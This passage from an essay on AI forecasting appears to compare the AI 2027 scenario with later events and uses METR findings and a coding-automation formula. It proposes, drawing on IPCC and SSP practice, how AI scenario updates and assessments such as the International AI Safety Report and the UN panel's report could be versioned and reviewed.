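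A single figure for pace also leaves out other ways that events differ from the scenario. *AI 2027* has China's AI projects merge in mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. It puts the leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of the others, while its authors judged the real lead to be 0 to 2 months. Slowing the scenario's timeline corrects the dates of events that still happen in the same order, but it doesn't account for the smaller lead.

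The August update also added a way to forecast coding automation from the speed-up that AI gives programmers:

*wait = d · log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))*

Here *u* is how many times faster programmers work with AI now, *U* is the speed-up at which AI could replace them, and *d* is the time *u* − 1 takes to double. Kokotajlo estimates that *u* is 2, *U* is 20 and *d* is five months, so the wait is 21 months, until about May 2028. If *u* is 1.04, which he treats as a rough lower limit based on a METR study, the wait is 44 months, until spring 2030. Uncertainty about how much AI helps programmers today therefore moves the date by almost two years.

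In November METR reported that progress at Anthropic, measured by how fast test scores were rising, was 1.9 times as fast as before, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In thezvi's reading, this was several months ahead of *AI 2027*, which has AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Progress therefore looks closer to the scenario's schedule than the August grade implied, though the two figures measure different things.

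### Assessing AI faster than the IPCC assesses climate

The closest AI equivalent of an IPCC assessment is the International AI Safety Report, which about a hundred experts write with the backing of some thirty governments. Editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, said the field moves too fast for a yearly publication, so the team added two short updates in October and November 2025, one on capabilities and one on safeguards.

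These updates came out faster but covered less. A reader of the October update learned about new capabilities within months, but had to look elsewhere for evidence on whether the safeguards had kept up. This seems a good trade-off as long as a full report still follows, because somebody has to consider all the evidence together.

The UN's scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members include Bengio as co-chair, published a preliminary report in July 2026, less than a year after the General Assembly created the panel. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the panel's definition of AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act". An influential 2019 definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, mentioned "human-defined objectives", but the panel's definition leaves out both people and objectives. Salvaggio also says the panel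 relied heavily on benchmarks without admitting how little they measure.

He blames the definition on the search for a neutral consensus, which a slower panel would also have needed. Speed may better explain the reliance on benchmarks. Companies publish scores on the day they release a model, whereas a study of how a model affected lawyers' work can take a year or more. An assessment written quickly will tend to contain many benchmark scores and few studies of effects, much as the IPCC had few impact studies based on its newest scenarios.

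Less review can also let errors through. A graph that accompanied *AI 2027* had an error in its time-horizon curve. Actual progress was 66 per cent of the predicted pace when measured against that curve, but 104 per cent when measured against a corrected curve. A journal's reviewers might have caught the mistake, although peer review misses errors too.

A long review can make a result useless. According to Infobae, METR finished its work at Anthropic on 29 October and published a week later. It saw no major obstacle to progress over the next twelve months, though its view of possible obstacles had changed several times during the work. Sixteen months of review might have settled some of these doubts, but the report would have come out in March 2028, four months after the end of the period it covered.

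### Keeping the questions while the numbers change

Climate researchers already update a scenario's numbers without replacing the rest of it. In 2024 they revised the SSPs' population and income figures but kept the five storylines. SSP2's projected population for 2100, for example, rose by about a billion. But "SSP2" now refers to two sets of figures, so researchers have to state which one they used.

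AI scenario writers could borrow this arrangement, with version numbers from the start. Reviewers would spend most of their time on the definitions, questions and storylines, which might last a year or two. A small team could then update the starting values every quarter and have one or two outsiders check the arithmetic. Even a quarterly schedule can be hard to keep. In April, the AI Futures Project planned to publish quarterly updates, but the next one came out in mid-August, labelled "Q2.5", partly because the staff had been busy with *Plan A*.

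It is most important to keep the questions the same over time. Lifland and colleagues' January history plots Kokotajlo's forecasts since 2018 as one line, but the forecasts answer different questions. His 2020 forecast was for a "point of no return", while his 2023 forecast was for the automation of 99 per cent of remote jobs. The team explains these differences, but a reader who sees only the line can't tell how much of each shift came from Kokotajlo changing his mind.

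Several newspapers made a related mistake in early 2026 by comparing the old forecast's most likely year with the new forecast's median, which made the delay look longer than it was. Scenario writers could make this mistake less likely by opening every update with the same statistic for the same milestone.

Some questions will still have to change. In August the AI Futures Project began forecasting what would happen if AI advanced as fast as technically possible, with no government slowdown. When a definition changes, forecasters could answer both the old and new questions once, so readers can see how much of the difference between forecasts comes from the wording. The team could likewise have graded *AI 2027* in August using both February's list of predictions and the new one.

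A scenario can also stay current longer if it is built around a question rather than a particular benchmark. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that the grading for many of the hardest problems on SWE-bench Verified rejected correct solutions. A scenario tied to that benchmark until 2030 would have to keep using a bad measure. If the question is whether AI can repair ordinary software without help, researchers can replace the benchmark and run the old and new versions on the same models for a while.

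Old versions should stay public. Kokotajlo and colleagues left the text of *AI 2027* unchanged and added a dated note about what they had meant by the year, so anyone can still compare the original predictions with later events. Each archived version should include its data and grading rules, because readers can't repeat the grading from the final percentage alone.

Old AI models are harder to archive. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some needed major changes to the software that runs the tests, and some were too far behind the best models to affect the trend. The new estimates for those 14 mostly fell within the old margins of error. Developers could make later comparisons easier by keeping withdrawn models available to evaluators.
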